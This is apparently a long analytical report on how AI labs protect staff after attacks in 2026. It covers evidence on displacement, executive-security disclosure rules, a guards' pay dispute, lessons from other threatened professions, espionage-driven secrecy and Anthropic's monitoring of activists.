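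A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. It found about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they mostly cover the same wave of hijackings and are much weaker evidence than five separate tests would be. Public Safety Canada's summary of the review reports that there were almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures, and that there was some evidence that certain measures increase terrorism.

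Counting incidents can also mislead, because the attacks that replace hijackings may hurt more people or fewer. The National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed well-protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people was greater. A lab that heavily protected its headquarters but left its staff exposed on the way home could similarly end up with fewer incidents and more harm to people.

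### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement. They also look for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which places or people near the protected ones become safer too. Guerette and Bowers (2009) looked for both in 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as better locks and lighting. Across 574 observations, they found displacement in 26 per cent and diffusion in 27 per cent. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction at the protected place.

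According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, readers should use the two percentages as a general guide, since they rest on two reviewers' judgements of whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Crime in a neighbouring street goes up or down for many reasons, and random changes alone would produce roughly equal numbers of apparent displacements and diffusions. However, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a review of police operations concentrated on small areas, also concluded that diffusion was more likely than displacement.

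### One determined attacker

Neither set of findings fits a lone attacker well. The crime studies are probably too optimistic, because a burglar wants money and can try another house or stay at home if one is too difficult, while a man who blames a particular research director for ruining his life is focused on that person, at least at first. The terrorism studies may be too pessimistic, because they include organisations with the people and money to plan a kidnapping once airports become difficult to attack, while a lone attacker may have only one plan and no means to make another.

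Some lone attackers pass over well-protected targets for easier ones, as the newspaper and Pittsburgh attackers did. Case studies seldom include people who found a locked door and gave up, so they can't show how common this is.

Suppose that, over many years, ten people set out to attack executives at home, and guards deter six of them. Three of the six give up, and the other three attack the office instead. Total attacks fall from ten to seven, but receptionists now face three attacks where they previously faced none. The company can prevent most of this shift by improving security at the office entrance and the executives' homes at the same time.

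Protective measures can also limit the harm from an attack they fail to deter. In April 2026 the fire burned the top of an outer gate, and police arrested the suspect at the headquarters before he got any further. One case is weak evidence, but a barrier that gives police a few more minutes to arrive is useful even against an attacker who does not care about his own safety.

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), an overview of economic research, lists another approach, which is to make non-violent acts easier. A government might do this by opening political routes, and a company can do it by answering letters, hearing complaints properly and sending someone senior to a public meeting. There is no good evidence that this prevents attacks on companies, but it harms nobody and a lab might reasonably do it.

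Labs will probably never have direct proof that their guards work. If attacks on labs happen once every two years and better protection halves the rate, researchers would need about 90 years of records before the change and 90 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A lab can instead test parts of its protection, such as how long a worrying phone call takes to reach someone who can act on it and whether the night receptionist knows whom to call.

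### What large companies do

Most large companies combine several kinds of protection, and the evidence for them is uneven.

*Reporting lines* give staff one place to report a threat, a strange visit or a worry about a colleague. They are the best-supported measure, because somebody usually knew something before an attack and most people who knew did not call the police. The line should be open to contractors, relatives and outsiders, including activists who dislike the company. The people who raised the alarm about the missing Stop AI co-founder were such outsiders. A company can run a reporting line without monitoring activists itself, and such monitoring harms public accountability.

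*Visitor control* includes reception desks, badges, and doors between the public area and the offices. It protects everybody inside and requires no judgement about who is dangerous. The airport studies are the closest evidence for it, though the danger may move elsewhere.

*Home and travel protection* ranges from better locks and alarms to guards and drivers. It suits the few people attackers target by name, and can protect their families as well. But it is expensive, and a family with a guard at the door loses much of its privacy.

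*Removal of personal data* means asking websites and data brokers to delete home addresses and phone numbers. It does not affect lists that people have already made, and nobody appears to have measured whether it prevents attacks. However, it is cheap enough to offer to every employee and does not require monitoring anyone.

*Liaison with police* means knowing beforehand whom to call and what information they need. Police can search a home or make an arrest, and they answer to courts for how they do it. A company that talks to them regularly should record what it tells them, so that someone can later check whether it treated a critic as a suspect.

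### Spending on executives and its disclosure

Company spending on protecting executives was already rising well before the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Among large American companies in the S&P 500, the median cost of a chief executive's security rose by 114 per cent between 2019 and 2023, or about 21 per cent a year, according to figures from the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis in Fortune (2025). Anthropic spent $2.75 million on guarding its chief executive in 2025, Lin reported in Fortune.

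Claims from the security industry need more caution. In April 2026 Dawn quoted a manager at a guard company who had seen "a clear uptick" in demand from technology companies. His company sells the service, and he gave no numbers. Even accurate spending figures would measure how worried companies are, which may differ a good deal from how much danger they face.

Filings are a better source because companies are legally responsible for their contents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally treats personal security as a perk and makes companies report it as part of executives' pay. Under a test dating from 2006, the National Law Review explains, a benefit is not a perk if it is "integrally and directly related" to an executive's duties. The SEC reads that phrase narrowly. Otherwise, a benefit with a personal aspect counts as a perk even if the company has a business reason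 for it, unless it is generally available to all employees on equal terms. This exception could favour measures such as the removal of personal data, if a company offers them to everyone.

Business groups and lawyers want the SEC to change its test for whether security counts as a perk. They say that chief executives remain targets outside the office, that investors have little use for the figure, and that boards sometimes delay or reduce protection to keep reported pay down. If that last claim is true, the rule could endanger people. But the disclosures are one of the few ways for employees and the public to see how much a company spends on its leaders' safety. At an SEC discussion in June 2025, several speakers objected to counting security as a perk but seemed open to disclosing it separately from pay, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC hosts roundtable on executive compensation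 disclosures*. Separate disclosure would keep the information public while removing the incentive to skimp on protection, and a yearly total does not show an attacker where guards are posted.

The SEC had not settled the matter by late summer 2026. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested treating some personal security as a necessity, the American radio station WIXX reported. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to cut pay disclosure for many smaller public companies but left the rules for the largest ones unchanged, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). In August it sent the White House another proposal on executive pay. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists the treatment of perks among the subjects under reconsideration. The existing requirements remain in force until the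 SEC adopts a final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026).

These rules apply to public companies, so a lab that stays private does not have to disclose its spending. In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed for a possible share offering.

### Duties to all staff

Employers' duty to protect staff extends far below the chief executive. Since July 2024, California's Senate Bill 553 (2023) has required most employers to write a workplace violence prevention plan with their employees' involvement. The plan must name the people responsible for it, explain how staff can report a threat without fear of retaliation, and describe how the employer will investigate. Employers must also train staff every year, log violent incidents and threats, and review the plan annually and after any incident. The log leaves out details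 that would identify the people involved, so it is safer to keep than a file on a named stranger.

The law has gaps that matter for labs. It does not cover employees who work remotely from a place they choose, and it may not cover a threat that a researcher receives at home through a private account. But a guard posted at an executive's house is at work there, as was the guard whom the firebombing suspect allegedly tried to kill.

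Where several employers share a workplace, the plan also has to explain how they will coordinate. Guards at most labs work for contractors, so a guard may report a threat to the contractor's supervisor without the lab's own security team ever learning of it. A joint incident log would be an easy way to prevent that.

ASIS International, the professional association for security managers, published a voluntary standard on workplace violence and armed attackers in 2020. It recommends that security, human resources and legal staff assess threats as a team. This is sensible, because a personnel officer may know about a bad dismissal that the guards have not heard of. Like the California law, the standard sets out good procedures, but following them does not show that anyone is safer.

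### The guards' pay dispute

The guards who protect staff at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta spent much of 2026 in a dispute over pay. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas. Their union, which represents about 14,000 guards, began negotiating a new contract in April. In *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026), the union's campaign, Stand for Security, says the contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents over four years. The guards wanted a path to a minimum of $30 an hour, better health care and more training.

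Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home on 24 and 25 August after Allied Universal warned of a possible strike. Maxwell's *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (2026) reported that the union denied having authorised or threatened a strike for that week. The guards authorised a strike on 2 September and marched past OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices to announce it, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported that thousands across California walked out on 18 September.

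Anthropic's order to stay at home was a cautious response to a very small risk. If attacks on labs happen once every two years, the chance of one in any two days is about one in 365, and the target might well be another company. But the order caused little disruption, because it lasted only two days and the company normally expects its staff in the office about a quarter of the time. It also put no one under suspicion. The episode shows how much a lab depends on a contractor for information about what happens at its own entrance, even when the contractor is a party to the dispute.

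Guards in California earn a median of $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in the state, according to 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies—and can't get a decent contract* (2026). Raising one full-time guard from the median to $30 would cost about $20,600 a year in wages. The $2.75 million that Anthropic spent on protecting its chief executive would cover that raise for about 133 guards. He is more likely to be targeted than any guard, so the comparison doesn't justify withdrawing his protection, but it does suggest that labs can afford to spend more on guards.

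The union argues that low pay and poor training make everyone less safe. This is a bargaining position, and nobody has shown that better-paid guards stop more attacks, but the argument about training is persuasive. KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026) reports that California requires 32 hours of training within six months of registration and eight more each year, mostly online, while San Francisco's police recruits spend 34 weeks in an academy. The Anthropic guard who rushed to stop the man with the envelope in April had only moments to work out whether he was an attacker or had come with a warning. An online course with little chance to ask questions is poor preparation for that. A bill before the state legislature in 2026 would have the state review guards' pay and set higher training standards.

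Guards can also hurt people. In April 2023 a guard in San Francisco shot dead a 24-year-old who, police said, had shoplifted goods worth $14, and in early 2026 another guard killed a man in a car park. No attack on an AI lab has killed anyone. The comparison is rough, because the city has thousands of guards and very few people who want to attack a lab, but it is still a good reason not to put armed guards wherever someone feels uneasy.

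### Four people at one lab

Suppose a lab has to decide how to protect four people in the weeks after an attack on another company. Police have arrested the attacker.

| Person | Fitting response | Too much | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive whose name and address were on the attacker's list | Tell her and her household at once; agree with police who does what; post a guard at her home for some weeks; improve locks and alarms permanently | Guards for every manager for years; files on everyone in the groups the attacker had joined | After two weeks and six weeks, before major court dates, then yearly |
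| A researcher who received a flood of abuse after an interview | Have a colleague read the messages; assess any that threaten her or mention an approach; help remove her address from websites | A bodyguard; a ban on interviews; a file on each person who insulted her | After two weeks, or at once if someone turns up or contacts her family |
| A receptionist whom nobody has threatened | Lock the door between lobby and offices; keep a second person within call; practise asking for help; let him refuse entry | An armed guard at the desk; searches of every visitor | Yearly, after any incident, and whenever the lab strengthens security elsewhere |
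| A researcher due to speak at a public event | Ask the organisers about known threats; put trained staff at the entrance and near the stage; leave room for protest and hostile questions | Cancelling without a specific threat; excluding critics; photographing the audience | The day before and the day after |

The executive's case is the most serious because someone targeted her specifically. With the attacker in custody, the remaining danger comes from anyone else who has seen the list and from people inspired by the attack. If the estimate of short-term contagion from mass killings is a fair guide, most of the added risk will have passed after six weeks, and the guard can probably leave then. The locks should stay because her address will still be known. If a stranger appears at the house in the fifth week, the lab should keep the guard beyond six weeks and ask the police to identify the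 person.

If 500 people insult a researcher, almost certainly none of them will attack her. A security team that investigates them all will have less time for the one who wrote, quite politely, that he had waited outside her building. His message justifies finding out more about him, but not about the other 499. A bodyguard might make her more frightened, and a ban on interviews would punish her for other people's behaviour. The lab should tell her what it knows and let her decide whether to go on speaking publicly.

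Receptionists should be protected even if nobody has threatened them, because the risk comes from the job, and the measures will also protect whoever holds it next. The lab should review these measures when it hires guards for an executive's home, since an attacker deterred there may come to the lobby instead. Receptionists should also have a say in the measures, as California law provides, because they know which visitors frighten them and which are just rude.

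Staff near the stage at a public event need instructions for when someone walks towards the speaker. They can practise with the case of OpenAI's chief executive, who received a subpoena on stage in November 2025. Staff who step in between, ask what the person wants and lead the speaker away can handle a process server and may stop an attacker, whereas staff who tackle anyone who approaches may injure an innocent person in front of an audience. Protection for the event ends when the speaker goes home. If nothing worse than shouting happened, the organisers can note that and delete any list of attendees they made for security.

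## Evidence from other threatened professions on openness and recruitment

Incident logs don't record when fear leads an AI researcher to turn down an interview or an applicant to decide against joining a lab, and no frontier AI lab appears to have published figures on either. Other professions have faced violence for much longer, and researchers have studied whether their members quit, went quiet or carried on. Most seem to have carried on, but attacks on abortion clinics reduced local services for years, and many local officials say that abuse has made them avoid controversial subjects.

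### Abortion clinics

Between 1973 and 2003, extremists carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, chemical attacks and murders against abortion providers in the United States. Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, studied how this violence affected the supply of abortions. Attackers tended to choose places with many abortions, and the abortion rate in counties that suffered an attack was nearly four times the rate in other counties with providers. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore make violence appear to increase abortions. To avoid this, Jacobson and Royer compared each county with itself before and after its first attack, and used the other counties to subtract national trends.

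After an attack on an abortion clinic, the number of providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6 to 9 per cent and the abortion rate by 8 to 9 per cent, and both stayed lower for several years. The number of providers performing 400 to 999 abortions a year fell by about a third, while the number performing 1,000 or more hardly changed. Jacobson and Royer suggest that the largest clinics, which often belong to a national chain, could afford repairs and extra security.

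The attacks mostly moved abortions elsewhere rather than preventing them. Providers in nearby counties made up for about two-thirds of the fall in abortions, and possibly all of it. Births to women in the attacked counties rose by about 1 per cent seven to eleven months after an attack and then returned to their earlier trend. The extra births account for only about a tenth of the missing abortions.

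Growing local hostility to abortion could have caused both the attacks and the decline, but Jacobson and Royer found no rise in local newspaper coverage of abortion before the attacks. Their results were similar, if slightly smaller, when they compared attacked counties only with each other. Fear seems to explain part of the decline, because the decline was no larger where an attack had caused more damage. After murders and attempted murders, the declines were nearly ten times the average, but there were only three such cases.

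Clinic workers also had reasons to be afraid that most lab staff do not have. A website listed more than 200 abortion providers with their photographs and addresses until lawsuits forced it offline in 2002. In 2005, a year with little violence, 23 per cent of clinics said at least one employee had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. The share of employees who resigned must have been much lower, since a clinic was counted even if it lost only one person.

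A large AI lab resembles the biggest clinics, which had the money to recover. Small AI safety organisations and university groups are more like the medium-sized clinics, and might close after an attack that a large lab would survive. Researchers can also move to another employer, much as patients travelled to another county. But the clinics faced a national campaign that lasted decades, so the study cannot show how people react to a single firebombing in which nobody was hurt.

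### Animal researchers and the Concordat on Openness

Animal researchers are a closer match for AI lab staff, because they are scientists whose work some people consider gravely wrong. In Britain, activists spent more than a decade trying to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Some attacked or threatened its staff, and others targeted people who worked for its suppliers and investors. A family in Staffordshire stopped breeding guinea pigs for laboratories after activists stole a relative's body from her grave.

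Some scientists gave up too. In 2006 a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, ended his research on monkeys after activists harassed him and his family at home. A colleague whose car activists burned in 2009 instead helped to organise a public rally in support of animal research. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers reacted in either way, and any such count would miss students who quietly chose another field.

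British institutions eventually responded to the hostility by disclosing more. In May 2014 a group of them launched the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, a voluntary code. Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, communicate better with the media and the public, give people opportunities to learn about the research, and report on their progress every year. Membership grew from 72 organisations in 2014 to 129 in 2025 (Hobson and Cruddace, 2025, *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025*).

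In the latest reporting year, 57 signatories let outside visitors into their animal facilities, 49 published how severe their procedures had actually been, and 19 showed pictures or videos of animals that the research had clearly harmed. But only 20 published minutes of their ethics committees, and six let journalists into their facilities. *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that critics call this kind of openness too selective to hold institutions to account. Signatories told Hobson and Cruddace that they find it hard to discuss the limitations of animal experiments in public.

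Activism against animal research was rising again in 2024 and 2025, but Hobson and Cruddace report that most signatories did not become less open. They suggest that fear of activists may no longer be the barrier it once was. Lack of time and money was a major obstacle, as was caution among senior leaders and researchers. Some signatories still asked for guidance on how to communicate while activism was increasing.

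This is encouraging but weak evidence that openness makes anyone safer. The Concordat began after courts jailed leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon in 2009, so policing may explain much of the calmer conditions. Institutions that considered openness dangerous could decline to sign. Most of the information also comes from the signatories, and the organisation that runs the Concordat exists to explain and defend animal research. Spain has a similar agreement, and the share of institutions there communicating publicly about animal research rose from 54 per cent in 2023 to 65 per cent in 2024, according to the European Animal Research Association's *Spanish animal research transparency continues to strengthen*. That shows institutions elsewhere can sustain the practice, but it doesn't measure the effect on threats.

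The most useful lesson for labs is that a company can disclose a lot about its work while protecting information about its employees. The public can judge how a lab tests its models without knowing where its researchers live. Labs could also copy the 65 signatories that mention animal research explicitly when they recruit or induct staff. Applicants who hear about past threats and the help available can make an informed choice. Some will withdraw, but they might otherwise have resigned after the first frightening message.

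Commercial secrecy limits the comparison. Companies that test drugs for clients told Hobson and Cruddace that confidentiality often prevents them from describing particular projects. AI labs have similar secrets, and they may be tempted to cite staff safety when they are really protecting their lead over competitors.

### Scientists who spoke about Covid-19

The pandemic made many scientists famous within weeks, just as a viral post can make an AI researcher famous. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had commented on Covid-19 in the media or online. More than two-thirds reported negative experiences as a result, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 per cent had received death threats, according to *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse*. The BBC's *Covid* reported that an American doctor who had given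 national interviews received a death threat by phone at home.

McKie's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* reports that the scientists who were trolled or personally attacked most often were the most likely to say that it had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media. One would expect this if abuse silences people, but the survey cannot establish how common that effect is, because scientists with bad experiences had more reason to answer and those who had withdrawn completely may have ignored the questionnaire.

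An experiment in Germany gives better evidence of cause and effect. In late 2020, Püttmann, Ruhose and Thomsen (2022), in *Academics’ Attitudes Toward Engaging in Public Discussions*, asked 4,091 tenured professors whether academics in their field should take part in public discussion more or less than they do. The survey first reminded one randomly chosen group that public engagement carries risks, and mentioned one virologist who had received death threats and another who had been sued. Without the reminder, 75.4 per cent of professors wanted more engagement. The reminder lowered that share by 6.7 percentage points, so about two-thirds still wanted more.

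The reminder reduced by more than a quarter the share of female professors who wanted much more engagement, but had no effect on that share among men. If AI researchers respond the same way, a lab could lose many of its female public speakers after an attack even if its total number of speakers stayed roughly the same.

The professors gave opinions about academics in general, and the experiment did not test whether anyone later refused an interview. Only about 11 per cent of the invited professors completed the survey, and they were unusually keen on public engagement. Reading a sentence about a stranger's death threats is also much milder than receiving a death threat. The results therefore probably apply more to the colleagues of a threatened researcher than to the researcher.

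Püttmann and colleagues also reminded professors that universities have a legal duty to share knowledge with society. This cut the share who wanted much more engagement by 6.6 points, from 23.8 per cent, a larger drop than the reminder about risks produced. A lab that responds to fear by ordering its researchers to give more interviews may therefore put them off further. Asking for volunteers and helping them deal with abuse would fit the evidence better.

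After abuse, some scientists censored themselves and others became more motivated to speak, according to research cited in *Public backlash against science communicators* (Mede and Volk, 2026). Mede and Volk interviewed 15 university communications staff in nine countries and found that few institutions had formal procedures or dedicated staff for handling backlash. They insist on distinguishing harassment from legitimate criticism, which can be rude and still be right. A lab that counts every hostile article as an attack on its staff will overestimate the danger and teach researchers to avoid questions they should answer.

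### Departures of US health officials

American health officials faced threats over mask rules and closures, and many left their jobs. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, 2022) used press reports to count 222 departures between March 2020 and January 2021, including 120 resignations, 58 retirements and 20 firings. In 80 of these cases (36 per cent), the official had reported harassment.

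That figure cannot be read as the share who left because of harassment. Ward and colleagues also found 34 officials who had seemed as if they might leave but stayed, and 32 of them had reported harassment. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that harassed officials were more likely to stay. The pattern probably arose because officials who stayed made the news mainly when something dramatic had happened to them, while a routine retirement was newsworthy in itself. The same problem affects the finding that only 10 of 30 officials who had received direct threats left.

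Ward and colleagues also used a survey of local health departments, which 583 departments answered, about a quarter of those asked. Of these, 43 per cent said someone had harassed their leaders, and 55 departments reported direct threats to a leader or a leader's family. Only 25 departments had lost a leader through political pressure or conflict. Ward and colleagues conclude that many threatened officials stayed and that explaining departures mainly by threats to safety may oversimplify what happened.

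Other studies suggest that public health officials left their jobs for a mixture of reasons. Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026), in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, analysed 50 newspaper articles and counted 28 resignations linked to harassment. One official resigned to protect her children, but she also had a promising offer of a nursing job. Newspapers choose striking cases, and Glenn and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates. In interviews for *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, former officials blamed the politicisation of their work, stress, a failing public health system, and a lack of support from county commissioners and the public. Officials in the focus groups for *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19* also often complained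 of a lack of support from their county boards.

Support seems to matter a great deal, but it does not always reach junior staff. A health official in King County, Washington, said in CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic* that the sheriff had supported him well when he received threats, but that abuse of front-line workers had led to early retirements and staff shortages. AI labs may have the same gap, since they protect their chief executives far more heavily than anyone else.

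AI researchers earn far more than these officials and do not have to enforce unpopular rules on their neighbours, which should make staying easier. But they can also find another well-paid job quickly, which makes leaving easier. The health studies are therefore a better guide to why threatened people want to leave than to how many AI researchers would leave.

### Local politicians and public access

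Elected officials meet the public as part of their job, so their experience shows how threats affect that contact. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, surveyed 1,744 local officeholders and 354 state legislators. More than 40 per cent of the legislators said someone had threatened or attacked them in the previous three years, according to Time. Almost 40 per cent of local officials, and half of the women in local office, said abuse had made them less willing to run for re-election or higher office.

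The Brennan Center reports that abuse also made about 20 per cent of state officeholders and 40 per cent of local ones less willing to work on controversial subjects. According to a summary published by Brewminate, it made 23 per cent of state legislators less likely to hold events in public spaces and about half of all officeholders reluctant to use social media.

The same summary reports that 53 per cent of state legislators believed abuse had deterred their colleagues from controversial topics, while only about 20 per cent of state officeholders said it had deterred them personally. Some of this gap is to be expected, because many colleagues can know of the same timid legislator. People may also be reluctant to admit their own fear, or may overestimate other people's. A lab that surveys its staff about this should therefore ask about their own decisions, such as whether they have refused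 an invitation in the last six months, and let them answer anonymously.

Fear can spread even when abuse does not increase. In surveys by Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative and its partner CivicPulse, local officials reported about as much hostility in the third quarter of 2025 as in the second. Yet the share who said that hostility made them less willing to take part in political and civic life mostly rose. Charlie Kirk's killing that September may have frightened officials who had not been threatened themselves, though the surveys cannot confirm this. If it did, an attack on one company could make researchers at another withdraw from public events, even if they receive no more abuse than before.

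Politicians who say they are less willing to stand again may still stand, so these surveys probably overstate how many will leave. The surveys are better evidence about small decisions, such as holding a meeting online, which take little effort and need no announcement. These decisions are even easier for AI researchers, most of whom have no duty to meet the public, so the effect on access could be larger at a lab than on a town council.

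### What is known about AI labs

Fear among the industry's leaders is well documented in The Wall Street Journal's reporting, but changes in their public behaviour are much harder to find. A photograph in an article by Constantin shows OpenAI's chief executive speaking at a Silicon Valley conference in November 2026, seven months after the firebombing. His behaviour is weak evidence of how the attack affected others, because he has guards and his job requires him to speak in public.

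Employees have also continued to speak publicly. More than 1,100 signed the open letter on the pace of AI development in July, three months after the firebombing, and the researcher who resigned in September became one of the best-known critics of the labs. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is safer than speaking alone, and we can't tell from either example how many people kept quiet out of fear.

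No lab appears to have published data on whether it has held fewer public events, removed staff profiles from its website or admitted fewer visitors since April. No one has published a survey of lab employees or applicants on whether the risk of violence has affected their plans. Anthropic's two days of home working in August are not evidence of such an effect, because the cause was a possible strike.

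A count of departures after an attack may include people who left for reasons other than violence. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a researcher left OpenAI in April 2026, the month of the firebombing, and later wrote that AI leaders could not afford to give up speed for security, even against foreign adversaries. His complaint was about spying and competition rather than violence against staff.

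Even complete personnel records might not reveal a modest rise in departures after an attack. A lab with 4,000 employees, 1 per cent of whom normally leave each month, would expect 120 departures in three months, and chance would typically move that number by about 11 in either direction. If an attack increased departures by a tenth, the lab would lose 12 more people, which it could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation. The effect might be much larger among the 50 employees who speak in public, but only one or two of them would normally leave in that time, so even a large increase could be due to chance.

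Asking people directly would work better. A lab could include a question about threats in its exit interviews, ask applicants who decline an offer why they did so, and count accepted and refused invitations to speak. It should have someone outside the security team analyse the answers, since that team has an interest in showing that the danger is serious. It could publish totals without naming anyone. These records would also show whether a researcher who withdrew after one attack came back six months later.

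### Espionage as a competing cause

Labs have become more closed for reasons unrelated to violence. In September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that one of the company's engineers planted it. Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

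OpenAI began tightening its security before anyone found the device, and in part before the firebombing. It hired a former FBI official to run corporate security in August 2025, eight months before the firebombing of its chief executive's home. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on securing its systems, AsiaOne reports. Employees had complained since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that too many colleagues could see sensitive work unrelated to their own. Comparing OpenAI before and after April 2026 would therefore attribute to the firebombing changes that had other causes.

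Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, describes similar measures at other companies. Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior managers need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community, some of them to watch its own staff for risks. In the filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so.

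That last problem is one of the few where spying and violence overlap. The man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees in April had also applied for a job under a false name. Checking applicants' identities can therefore protect staff as well as secrets, though it would not have stopped him from posting a threat. For most other measures, it is easier to tell whether they are meant to prevent spying or violence.

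| Change at a lab | Danger it mainly addresses | Likely effect on openness or recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and better locks at executives' homes | Violence | Little effect on either |
| Limits on which research files employees can open | Spying | Slower work and less internal criticism |
| Closer checks on job applicants | Mostly spying | Slower hiring; may deter applicants from abroad |
| Offices with areas that most employees cannot enter | Mostly spying, though it also slows an intruder | Less contact between teams, and fewer visitors |
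| Removal of employees' names from websites and papers | Violence and harassment, though it also hinders rival recruiters | Outsiders find it harder to question researchers |
| Less technical detail in published research | Spying and competition | Outsiders find it harder to check the company's claims |

A lab's publications can help show why it has become less open. If it still publishes the same research but stops naming the researchers, fear of harassment is a likely reason. If it keeps the names but leaves out the methods, it is probably protecting secrets from spies or competitors. A lab that does both should explain each decision separately, because concern for researchers' safety does not justify hiding safety test results.

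### Security rules at nuclear weapons laboratories

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have tried for decades to combine scientific work with strict controls against spying. In 1999, during an alarm about Chinese espionage, prosecutors charged a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos with mishandling secret files, but the case largely collapsed the next year. The government also introduced lie-detector tests for many laboratory employees. Asian American academic groups responded by urging scientists not to take jobs at the laboratories. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for screening staff and warned that they could drive skilled people away.

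This history shows that a security measure can unintentionally harm recruitment. Innocent people resent suspicion, especially when it seems based on their nationality or ancestry. AI labs employ many researchers from abroad, and the suspect in the recording case is a Saudi citizen, so managers may feel pressure to distrust everyone with a similar background. Such profiling would identify spies as poorly as profiling by belief identifies attackers.

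It is much harder to say how many scientists the laboratories lost. Complaints and calls for a boycott do not show how many people applied, and hiring in those years also depended on budgets and technology companies' high salaries. An AI lab can pay more than a government laboratory, which may persuade some people to accept intrusive checks. But its researchers can also choose among more employers, so a lab that watches its staff much more closely than its rivals could lose people quickly. If all the labs adopt the same rules, fewer researchers will move between them, and those who object most may go to universities or leave the field.

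## Records of lab monitoring and the effect on public accountability

As well as checking their own staff, labs watch people outside the company, including protesters, angry customers and users of their chatbots. A researcher who resents the checks can look for another job, but most of these outsiders never learn that they are being watched. Public knowledge of this monitoring comes mainly from a magazine investigation, police records and leaked government papers. These sources show that Anthropic follows some individuals over time and reports some users to the police, and that American police agencies have listed lawful criticism of AI in papers about extremism. No public record shows that a lab has used its files to punish or silence a critic.

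### Anthropic's monitoring of outsiders

In September 2026 Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, wrote in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to track activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He relied on a job posting, a podcast interview that two of the company's security managers gave in 2025, and statements Anthropic had made to other publications. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

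In the interview, one manager described an executive's trip to a large city. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, told Anthropic that the organisers of a protest had moved it earlier. This gave the security team about an hour to change the executive's route. The manager said the trip was the year before, so it probably took place in 2024, long before the firebombing.

Boguslaw presents the episode as monitoring of activists, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a technology journalist who mocked it as a surveillance system for avoiding the public. The manager described something milder. He did not say that the protest was about AI, and nothing in his account suggests that Anthropic recorded who took part. A taxi company might use the same information. The practice still reduces accountability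 somewhat, because an executive who always hears about protests in time never has to meet the protesters.

The job posting is more worrying. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to identify, track and investigate global threats. The posting lists activism as a threat alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states, and the work includes collecting publicly available information on "specific threats, actors, and events". Security departments often use "activism" for anything that might block an entrance or disrupt a conference, and a lab has good reason to plan for that. But the posting covers people as well as events and does not limit activism to unlawful or violent acts, so a new employee who took it literally could open a file on the leader of a peaceful campaign.

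Anthropic's best argument for keeping records comes from its person-of-interest process. In July 2026 the company told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time, "allowing us to catch escalation patterns early". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. One odd letter means little, but a letter followed by a visit is more worrying, and staff can connect the two only if someone has kept the letter.

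The argument would be stronger if Anthropic said how many people it follows. Four people involved in incidents would be one in ten if it follows 40 people, and one in a thousand if it follows 4,000. A team is also more likely to notice and report what someone does if it is already watching him, so there would be some overlap even if it had chosen people badly. None of the reported incidents is known to have led to violence, so the overlap does not show that the process has stopped an attack.

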